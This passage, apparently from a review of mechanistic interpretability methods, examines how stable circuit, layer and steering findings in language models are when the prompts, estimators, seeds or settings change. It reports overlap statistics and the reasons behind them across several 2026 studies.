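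Changing the cut-off can have the same effect even when the scores stay fixed. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, scored the edges between learned features once per prompt and then pruned them with nine combinations of cut-offs. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B. Parekh chose the combinations so that no circuit would contain another, so circuits from more typical combinations might agree better. The disagreement was mostly about weak edges. In a larger test with 25 combinations, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one.

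Researchers can also leave out borderline parts. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image classifiers, includes a part only when the evidence for it is clear, and reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with different random seeds. This rule makes the reported circuit more stable but leaves undecided whether the borderline parts belong in it.

### How much circuits overlap when the prompts change

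Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks. For the bootstrap test, they made 100 datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. They also tested paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same family. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

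| Change | Average Jaccard index | Average over the five shared cases | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 |

The middle column covers only the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests, because the paraphrase test did not include subject-verb agreement. Bootstrap resampling looks even worse in this fairer comparison.

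Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than using new ones, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The circuit errors also suggest that something else differed between the tests. For Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but another difference between the tests could also explain these results.

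The most informative case is IOI in GPT-2 small, where bootstrap circuits had an error of 11% and a Jaccard index of 0.67. Circuits for this task had about 20 edges under the default settings, and two 20-edge circuits with an index of 0.67 share 16 edges. Random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.0003. So most of the circuit recurs, although the index is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as the minimum for a stable circuit.

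Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small has a perfect score of 1.00 because the circuit is a single edge. Excluding this case lowers the bootstrap average from 0.56 to 0.50. The two Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small on IOI, with indices of 0.39 and 0.34.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports similar overlap for circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The edges found from two draws of example texts had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy.

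### Changing the settings or the estimator

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the analysis. In their most striking example, Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. The reference analysis replaced activations with their average and summed the scores, while the other replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts and took the median score.

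The sizes of the circuits help explain the low overlap. The reference circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, so their index could not have exceeded 0.36. An index of 0.086 means they shared three edges. Switching only from averages to corrupted activations gave a circuit of 16 edges with an index of 0.571, which means all 16 were among the original 28 and the change only removed edges. The switch to the median therefore caused most of the disagreement. In GPT-2 small, the same switch left the IOI circuit unchanged.

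Some of the unstable circuits may have had little effect on the model's output. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, five settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, as would happen if none of them had much effect. Instability among such circuits shows that the procedure is unreliable at that size, but it is weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms for the task.

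Circuits overlapped more than chance would predict, even when the analysis changed a lot. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5% of them. Mahale's multiverse study also found that circuits agreed more than random circuits of the same size.

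A bigger change of estimator can alter a circuit more than a change of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that it passes backwards through the network by fixed rules. They tested five models on six tasks, selecting the top 10% of components for each prompt and building the circuit from those selected for at least half the prompts. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the two estimators' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

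Within one task, EAP-IG was very consistent at this level. A median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit belonged to the shared task circuit, compared with 3.9% when the parts were single neurons. But much of that consistency could come from EAP-IG selecting mostly MLP layers, which made up more than 93% of the parts in its circuits in the Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, of which 26 are MLP layers, so a circuit containing 10% of them has 23 parts. Any two circuits with 22 MLP layers each must share at least 18 of those layers, whatever the prompts. In line with this, ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's.

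An estimator can also be stable and wrong. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested EAP and EAP-IG on 16 small artificial transformers whose true circuits are known. Their error counts did not change between runs in 11 of the 16 cases, but about three quarters of the two estimators' errors were real edges they had missed.

### A better-founded estimator

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps. Write aₖ for an activation after k steps and gₖ for the gradient of the output with respect to it. The EAP-IG score is the total change in the activation times the average gradient:

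(a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + … + g_{K−1}) / K.

But equal steps in the input need not produce equal steps in the activation. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that occurred during that step:

g₀(a₁ − a₀) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1}).

A version of their counterexample shows the difference. Over three steps, one edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and CEAP gives the same score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the mean gradient and gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11. A second edge's activation rises by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore wrongly ranks the first edge above the second.

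Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. In real transformers, later layers combine the contributions of earlier ones, so the theorem supports CEAP but does not guarantee that its rankings are correct.

Researchers tested the stability of CEAP and EAP-IG circuits on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each prompt template separately. CEAP circuits from different sets overlapped more than EAP-IG circuits did, or about as much, depending on the model, task and circuit size. CEAP circuits were not consistently more faithful.

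CEAP therefore removes some of the variation that comes from resampling, but in some cases almost none. Wu and colleagues plot the results without giving an overall percentage reduction. No estimator can remove the real differences between prompts, and a hard cut-off will still keep some edges and drop others with nearly equal scores.

### Different wordings can use different circuits

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to prompt templates. They used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

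Grammar may explain part of this split. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with "senators", several words back. In "The teachers the parent", it has to agree with the last word, "parent". Both prompts involve agreement, but only the first requires edges that carry information across the sentence.

Wu and colleagues used these two prompts as an example of how a circuit can fail to transfer. The prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. When they ran the second prompt with the first prompt's circuit, the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one went from 0.120 to −0.224, so the wrong form became the more likely answer. Transfer in the other direction mostly worked, with the difference falling only from 0.353 to 0.257.

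Training models to have mostly zero weights gives smaller circuits, but it did not solve the problem. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between templates rose only from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. Overlap between different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been reusing more parts across tasks.

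Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied circuits that two models use to rate text. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as using different examples. In one case, the index was 0.75 after rewording and 0.65 to 0.70 between two halves of the same data, where chance was below 0.05. Renaming the labels in the prompt lowered the index by a further 0.10 to 0.25.

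Even very different prompts can share heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompting shared an average of 73% of one type of task-related head. But a shared head can respond to different signals in different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found this for GPT-2 small's name mover 9.9, which had the same role whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Head 3.2 in one template also carried nearly the same signal as head 4.7 in the other. Across the two templates, the roles were more stable than the edges or the heads that filled them.

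### A control that depended on one random draw

The comparison used to test a circuit can also be unstable. Researchers often ablate the proposed heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used this test on induction heads in Pythia 1B, with random token sequences that the model could complete by copying. The intact model was right 4.05% of the time. Ablating the 11 induction heads reduced this to 0%, but ablating the random heads raised it to 36.05%.

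Xu repeated the control with eight other random choices of heads. Accuracy averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 percentage points, and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The seed only determined which heads Xu ablated, so the model was the same each time. Further ablations did not explain why the first choice had such a large effect.

The claim that the induction heads are necessary still holds, because every control was more accurate than the model without those heads. But someone who saw only the first draw might have concluded that removing random heads greatly improves copying. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Here, the average of five draws would still have a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the original accuracy. In OLMo 1B, one draw would have been enough, since the first gave 0.90% and the other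 eight averaged 1.12%.

### Does a head's state carry its role into a new prompt?

A head can be important for every prompt in a dataset without having the role researchers assign to it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. If a head's activation specifies addition, copying it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

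One head in the first layer of Qwen 2.5 7B looked like a good candidate on questions about times. It was the leading member of a set of five heads, and removing the set hurt performance on these questions much more than on any others. The set's activations also contained readable information about the task. Restoring the head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

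Quirke then copied the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. Copying from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target had a larger effect, 1.338. The activation therefore apparently carried general information about its original prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

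No head or set of heads in this test transferred a computation cleanly. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The models could still have a transferable "add" signal in the MLP layers or spread over many heads.

The general approach worked in some positive controls. Adding a known task direction to Qwen's residual stream raised its success rate on an ambiguous prompt from 0.267 to 0.800. Adding the same direction did not override an explicit instruction to do something else, and overriding an instruction is closer to what the head test required. In a small model that Quirke trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control, but only one of three training runs produced a signal strong enough to test.

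There is therefore good evidence that the Qwen head matters for questions about times, but not that it selects addition. Only the second claim predicts what the head's activation will do in a different prompt.

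## Are claims about layers and layer bands more stable than claims about their parts?

Some experiments find that layers are more stable than heads. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B moves a value it has computed, such as an object's location after a swap, to the position where it must answer. Mazaheri copied one part's activation from a donor prompt and measured how far the donor's value rose in the model's ranking of possible tokens. A random seed determined each prompt's donor.

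The test covered 42 parts, from single heads to the whole residual stream at one layer, with 140 pairs of prompts. Under four random pairings, 21, 19, 15 and 23 parts had significant effects, but only 14 were significant in all four. Ten of the twelve parts whose significance depended on the pairing were single heads in layer 39.

Those ten heads also had tiny effects, of 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the residual stream at the same layer had effects of 0.035 to 0.051. Three heads in layer 39 with larger effects, of about 0.006 to 0.015, were significant every time. The ten may therefore be unstable because their effects are close to the significance cut-off, rather than because they are single heads. The two explanations are hard to separate because a single head usually has a smaller effect than its whole layer.

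Mazaheri also patched the whole stream, one layer at a time, in a task that depends on recognising a passage's language. The table gives the rate at which the model switched to the answer implied by the donor's language, minus the average rate for the other wrong answers.

| Layer patched | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| 39 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
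| 42 | 0.367 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| 45 | 0.227 | 0.330 | 0.337 |

The band recurred in every pairing, with a significant effect at all four layers and none at layers 24 to 33. The strongest layer varied, from 39 or 42 in the first pairing to 45 in the second and 39 in the third. The effect continued above layer 45, but accuracy there fell to about 20%, which suggests that the patch was replacing the whole computation. Mazaheri therefore relies only on layers 36 to 42, which are 56% to 66% of the way up the model.

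In Gemma 4 31B, one of the twelve layers tested met the same standard, and it was 60% of the way through the model. Two of the twelve were in Qwen's range, so a layer picked at random would have matched about one time in six. Llama 3.1 8B did the task too poorly for the test to work.

Changing the measure moved the peak further than changing the donors did. The value was most visible in Qwen's residual stream at layer 26 on one measure and at layer 41 on another. Both layers are in the middle third of the model, so the claim that visibility peaks in the middle layers would hold on both measures, unlike the claim that it peaks at layer 26.

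### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale compared claims about layer bands with claims about edges across thousands of analyses of one task, IOI in GPT-2 small. The preregistered study varied seven choices: the scoring objective, the ablation method, the way of corrupting prompts, the metric for judging a circuit, the cut-off, the wording of the prompts and the seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring objectives always crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a claim.

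The circuits shared few edges, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04. Of the claims, 47.9% were about early layers, 43.6% about late layers and 8.5% about middle layers. Two analysts making defensible choices could therefore easily have reported opposite conclusions about where GPT-2 small does the task.

The rule also produced more detailed claims, by adding the size of the circuit and then the part of the sentence that mattered most.

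| Content of the claim | Categories | Flip rate | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer band | 3 | 0.573 | 0.667 | 86% |
| Band and circuit size | 9 | 0.732 | 0.889 | 82% |
| Band, size and part of the sentence | 12 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 84% |

Coarser claims flipped less often, but the three flip rates are almost the same when each is taken as a share of its maximum. The difference seems to come mainly from coarser claims leaving fewer ways to disagree.

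No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the metric lowered the nine-category flip rate from 0.732 to 0.594, and fixing any other choice lowered it by at most about 0.03. Fixing the seed lowered it by less than 0.001.

### How circuit size affects the result

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. About a third had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Pairs with one circuit of each of these sizes make up 18% of all pairs, and their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.001 even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. The median of 0.04 therefore partly reflects differences in circuit size.

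A circuit's size also affects which layer band it is assigned to. Mahale's counts imply that all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges were labelled "early", while 68% of the smaller circuits were labelled "late". The near-even split between early and late layers is therefore largely a split between large and small circuits. Random circuits of 1,000 edges touch every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. If the largest real circuits do too, every band contains the same number of their parts, and the "early" label may only be the result of how the labelling rule breaks ties.

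When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate for bands fell to 0.27, against 0.38 for random circuits. Bands therefore agreed 73% of the time, where chance would give 62%. After the kappa-style correction, that agreement is 0.29, so the band carries some information about the model.

Even a flip rate of 0.27 overstates how stable the bands are. About 40% of the equal-size pairs come from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, where both circuits in a pair always get the same label, whether they are real or random. Without those pairs, the flip rate would be about 0.45 for real circuits and 0.63 for random ones. The corrected score would stay at 0.29, because removing pairs that never disagree raises both flip rates by the same factor.

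Another concern is that 52% of specifications were discarded because no circuit passed the cut-off. The discard rate was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit reduces the model's performance, and 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied over half of the surviving claims instead of a quarter. Because the choice of metric affected the claims more than any other choice, a balanced sample could have a higher or lower flip rate.

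The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026. A larger model has more layers on which results could differ, but it might also separate its processing more clearly by depth.

### What patching one part at a time can miss

Fewer, larger units might also be easier to study because they can interact in fewer ways. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove a relevant theorem about "sites". A site is the output of one component, such as a head or an attention layer, summarised by a single number.

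Let a and b be the changes in two sites' outputs from their values on the clean prompt, and suppose neither site feeds into the other. Compare two hypotheses about the model's output:

y = a + b

y = a + b + ab.

Patching one site at a time leaves either a or b at zero, so the two hypotheses make the same prediction. They differ only when both sites change. With a = b = 1, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 3.

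The theorem counts how many such differences patching can miss. Suppose the output could be any cubic polynomial in k sites. Such a polynomial has (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6 coefficients. Patching one site explores a straight line through the clean state, on which the polynomial has a constant and three further coefficients. The constant is the same for every line, so patching all k sites separately determines 1 + 3k quantities. The share left unresolved is

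1 − 6(1 + 3k) / [(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)].

This gives 30.0% for two sites and 71.4% for five. The same numbers hold when one site feeds another, as long as the connection is linear apart from a constant.

The theorem is not stated in terms of granularity, but the formula gives 91.9% for 12 sites, the number of attention layers in GPT-2 small, and 99.9% for 144, the number of attention heads. An analyst who patches whole layers therefore has fewer interactions to rule out than one who patches heads. But summarising a layer by one number discards more information than summarising a head that way. An analyst who assumes that all effects are additive leaves nothing unresolved at either level.

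Real connections also aren't exactly linear. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in three trained models, patching one layer at a time could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection was over ten times more visible when they patched both layers together.

They also tested whether an interaction between heads matters in IOI. They set a name mover's output by hand and measured its effect on the logit difference before and after changing an S-inhibition head. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, although individual changes within a run could be much larger. The separately measured effects of these heads are therefore almost additive. This would not hold for the backup name movers, which have little effect until an analyst removes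 the main ones.

### Where steering works best

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its residual stream, usually at one layer. Users must choose that layer, so many papers report which layer works best.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered three models that accept text, audio and images towards particular emotions. The best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way up in every model, while the layer where a simple classifier could best read the emotion ranged from 29% to 100%. The researchers call the steering band an architectural invariant, but if one layer were picked at random from each model, the three would fall within a span that narrow about one time in six.

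Their estimate that steering in the band is 26 times as effective as steering at layer 27 in one model is also hard to interpret. It compares steering at four layers at once with steering at a single layer. Steering at layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as at layer 27, and neither single-layer effect was clearly different from zero.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives the best layer for four behaviours in three models. The percentages are the share of cases in which steering at that layer pushed the output the wrong way (the anti-steer rate).

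| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The paper describes the best layers for toxicity and refusal as varying across models. For both, however, the later best layers come from models where steering usually backfired even at that layer. In models where steering usually worked, the best layer was between 8 and 10. A "best layer" means little in a model where no layer works well, though with so few cases the agreement among the other models could be a coincidence.

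The best layer also depends on the concept and on how the model acquired it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective region varies so much between concepts that testing a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models trained to have known quirks. In a 16-layer OLMo model with a quirk about Italian food, steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones, but later layers worked better for a quirk about military submarines.

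Even for one behaviour in one model, the best layer to steer changes from prompt to prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) searched all the layers of two chat models for each prompt in 13 datasets. On average, a prompt's best layer was 3.8 layers from the best overall layer in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B, which has 40. If the best layers were spread evenly, these averages would be at least 8 and 10. The best layers therefore cluster loosely, though some were early or late in the model.

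Gadgil and colleagues found that using each prompt's own best layer raised their measure of steering success by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Picking the best layer after seeing the results can only help, so these gains overstate what is achievable. But they also trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, and it did better than a fixed layer on new prompts, so some of the variation in the best layer between prompts must be systematic.

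A rule for choosing the layer to steer may generalise better than a layer number. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) recommends steering at the layer where a concept is most accessible to a linear readout of the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, this achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five concept families. The ordering of layers was robust across models.

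But whether the rule works depends on how accessibility is measured. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) chose the layers where activations most clearly separated examples of a behaviour from counterexamples. This worked for most behaviours when the activations were averaged over tokens. With only the last token, the same method selected layers 24 to 30 in Qwen for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), hallucination and sycophancy, although the best layers were between 14 and 18.

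### Where models recall facts

The best-known claim about depth concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the tokens of a fact's subject, then restored activations from a run without noise to see which ones brought back the right answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise on "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

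Meng and colleagues used tracing and found two sites. The early site is at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, and consists mainly of MLP layers. The late site is at the end of the prompt, in the upper layers, and consists mainly of attention. The early site remained when they changed how they corrupted the prompt.

When researchers trace MLP or attention layers, they usually test bands of layers, even if they plot the result layer by layer. Restoring a single layer has little effect, so they restore several neighbouring layers at once, five by default in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. With that setting, a peak at layer 15 means that restoring layers 13 to 17 together recovered the answer best, but it does not show that restoring layer 15 alone would do the same.

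The division between early MLP layers and late attention is clearer on average than in individual prompts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found no clean division for many facts. The division disappeared for determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") and was less apparent for subject-verb agreement.

Rewording a fact can also change which layer tracing identifies. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced a fact about the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Tracing identified layers 12, 16 and 20 for three wordings of that fact, and layers 18 and 14 for two wordings about the Space Needle. The researchers tested only a few facts, but they conclude that tracing tends to find a similar region without reliably identifying one layer.

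Whether this counts as a stable band depends on where the boundaries are. If we divide the 48 layers into thirds, layers 12 and 14 are in the early third and layers 16, 18 and 20 are in the middle third, so both facts change band when reworded. But all five results are between 25% and 42% of the way up, so "about a third of the way up, give or take a tenth" would have covered every wording.

The early site has also appeared in other model families, though the parts involved differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had the largest effects. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects. The claim about early layers at the last token of the subject therefore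 held more widely than the claim about early MLP layers.

The difference between MLP and attention also depends on the estimator. Choe and colleagues restored an activation in Qwen 2.5 1.5B while keeping one layer corrupted. This reduced the restored effect by 83.6% for the most important MLP layer, but by only 8.3% for the most important attention layer. When they instead zeroed the output of five consecutive attention layers, recall fell sharply. They trust the second result more because information can bypass one blocked attention layer. But zeroing five layers is a much larger intervention, and those attention layers may be necessary for recall without storing the facts.

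The families are not perfectly consistent either. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large under tracing. In Llama 3.2 3B, it mattered when the researchers zeroed layers but not when they used tracing.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site in two ordinary language models and in two masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. One of the diffusion models, Dream, also shared an early attention contribution with Qwen. Dream started from Qwen's weights, so its agreement with Qwen is not independent evidence.

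Changing the kind of input can remove the early site. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested, but only the late one in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model. The layers used to recall a fact about a landmark from its name may therefore play no such role when the input is a photograph of it.

### Stages of processing

A broader claim is that all language models go through similar stages in the same order. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages after comparing eight models:

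1. Detokenization combines nearby tokens into words and phrases.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about the task and the things mentioned.
3. Prediction ensembling begins around halfway and turns this information into candidate next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening, in the last layer, removes information that would blur the prediction.

Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers preserved 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Models were most sensitive to skipping early and late layers and much less sensitive in the middle, where Bali and colleagues also found the heads that matched least well across seeds. This robustness makes precise claims about individual middle layers harder to support. If a model works almost as well without layer 14, or with layers 14 and 15 swapped, any specific role layer 14 has is probably dispensable or shared with its neighbours.

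The boundaries between stages are also uncertain. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that attention to the previous five tokens declines gradually, as does the contribution of attention relative to MLP layers. Both changes are used as evidence for the stages, but an analyst could place a boundary at many points along either one. The stages could still occur in the same order in every model.

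The depth of a narrower signal can depend on the data as much as on the model. *TriLens* (2026) looked for the layer where a model's uncertainty best distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The signal peaked in early or middle layers on some datasets that supply the relevant text, but only near the last layer on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

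The ranking of layers sometimes changes because the differences between them are too small to measure. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), a classifier trained on layer 1 was 97.48% accurate, and one trained on layer 2 was 97.31% accurate. With a different random seed for the classifier, layer 2 was ahead, by 97.48% to 97.38%. A measure that also accounts for how easily the classifier learns the task gave stable scores that clearly separated the layers.

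Retraining the language model can also move a mechanism by a layer. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott looked for the head that attends most strongly to the word that settles an ambiguous noun's meaning, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". Across nine seeds of the six-layer Pythia-14M, it was in layer 3 in about half of the models and in layer 4 in the others. The head was therefore always in the middle third of the model, but the seeds split almost evenly between the first half and the second. Some of these heads may be the previous-token heads that Trott found in the same two layers, since the disambiguating word comes directly before the noun.

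Matching layers by number can also create a difference between models when the same layer number falls at different stages of their processing. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared a refusal-related circuit in a Llama and an OLMo model. The models differed by 1.03 on a score for how the circuit responds to patching, but at the depth tested, Llama's response was already settled and OLMo's was not. When the comparison used a layer before either response was settled, the gap shrank to 0.26. The remaining gap arose because Llama's circuit responded to moral content in general, while OLMo's responded more specifically to harm.

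## When the parts differ, is the computation the same?

Two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same steps. A model may contain many subgraphs that can run the same algorithm, in which case analyses differ mainly in which one the search returned. But models may also solve a task by several methods, with different analyses finding different ones. Low edge overlap is compatible with both explanations.

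### Roles that outlast the heads

Early evidence that the computation can stay the same when the parts differ came from models at different points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), stopped doing so late in training, just as head 11.0 began doing this more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady.

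To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they divided IOI into three steps. Induction and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers, and the name movers write the answer together with copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated name. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that filled each role and used path patching to compute

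share = (effect of ablating those heads) / (effect of ablating every part that could influence the same step).

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, and they were high in larger models too, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Pythia-160m had no duplicate token heads in its circuit.

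This is good evidence that the three steps persist, but a share of 50% means another method could account for the rest. The share for the last step also combines name movers with copy suppression heads, so it could stay the same if a model stopped boosting the right name and began suppressing the wrong one. Whether that would count as a new algorithm depends on how finely we describe the algorithm. Tigges and colleagues followed a single training run at each size, all on the same data, so their results are stronger evidence about further training than about retraining from a new seed.

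Role labels are sometimes imprecise. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160m a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that, on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label therefore does not describe what the head usually does, though the head may be more consistent on IOI prompts.

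Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test of shared function that needs no labels. They swapped the weights of two heads and used the change in the model's predictions as the distance between the heads, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They then scored how well published groups of heads matched these distances, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published IOI groups scored 0.21 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in Pythia-160m, compared with −0.28 and −0.24 for random groups. The published groups therefore reflect a real but weak similarity in function.

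### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the hopeful reading more directly, by running circuits on prompts other than the ones used to find them. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The correct continuation was the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. Together, the four bands covered words that occur about 1 to 190 times per million tokens of Pythia's training text. A fifth, control condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. All five conditions used the same copying rule and words matched for length.

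The researchers found circuits with ACDC, an automated search that goes through a model's edges and removes those that barely affect the output. They ran it on five models under five conditions, with three samples of prompts for each combination, and obtained 75 circuits. The table gives the average overlap between circuits (Jaccard index) and their average accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
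|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. Most of the structural variation was present between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, two such searches found circuits with an overlap of only 0.385, though random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.014. Despite these differences, circuits lost only one to three percentage points of accuracy, on average, when tested in another condition.

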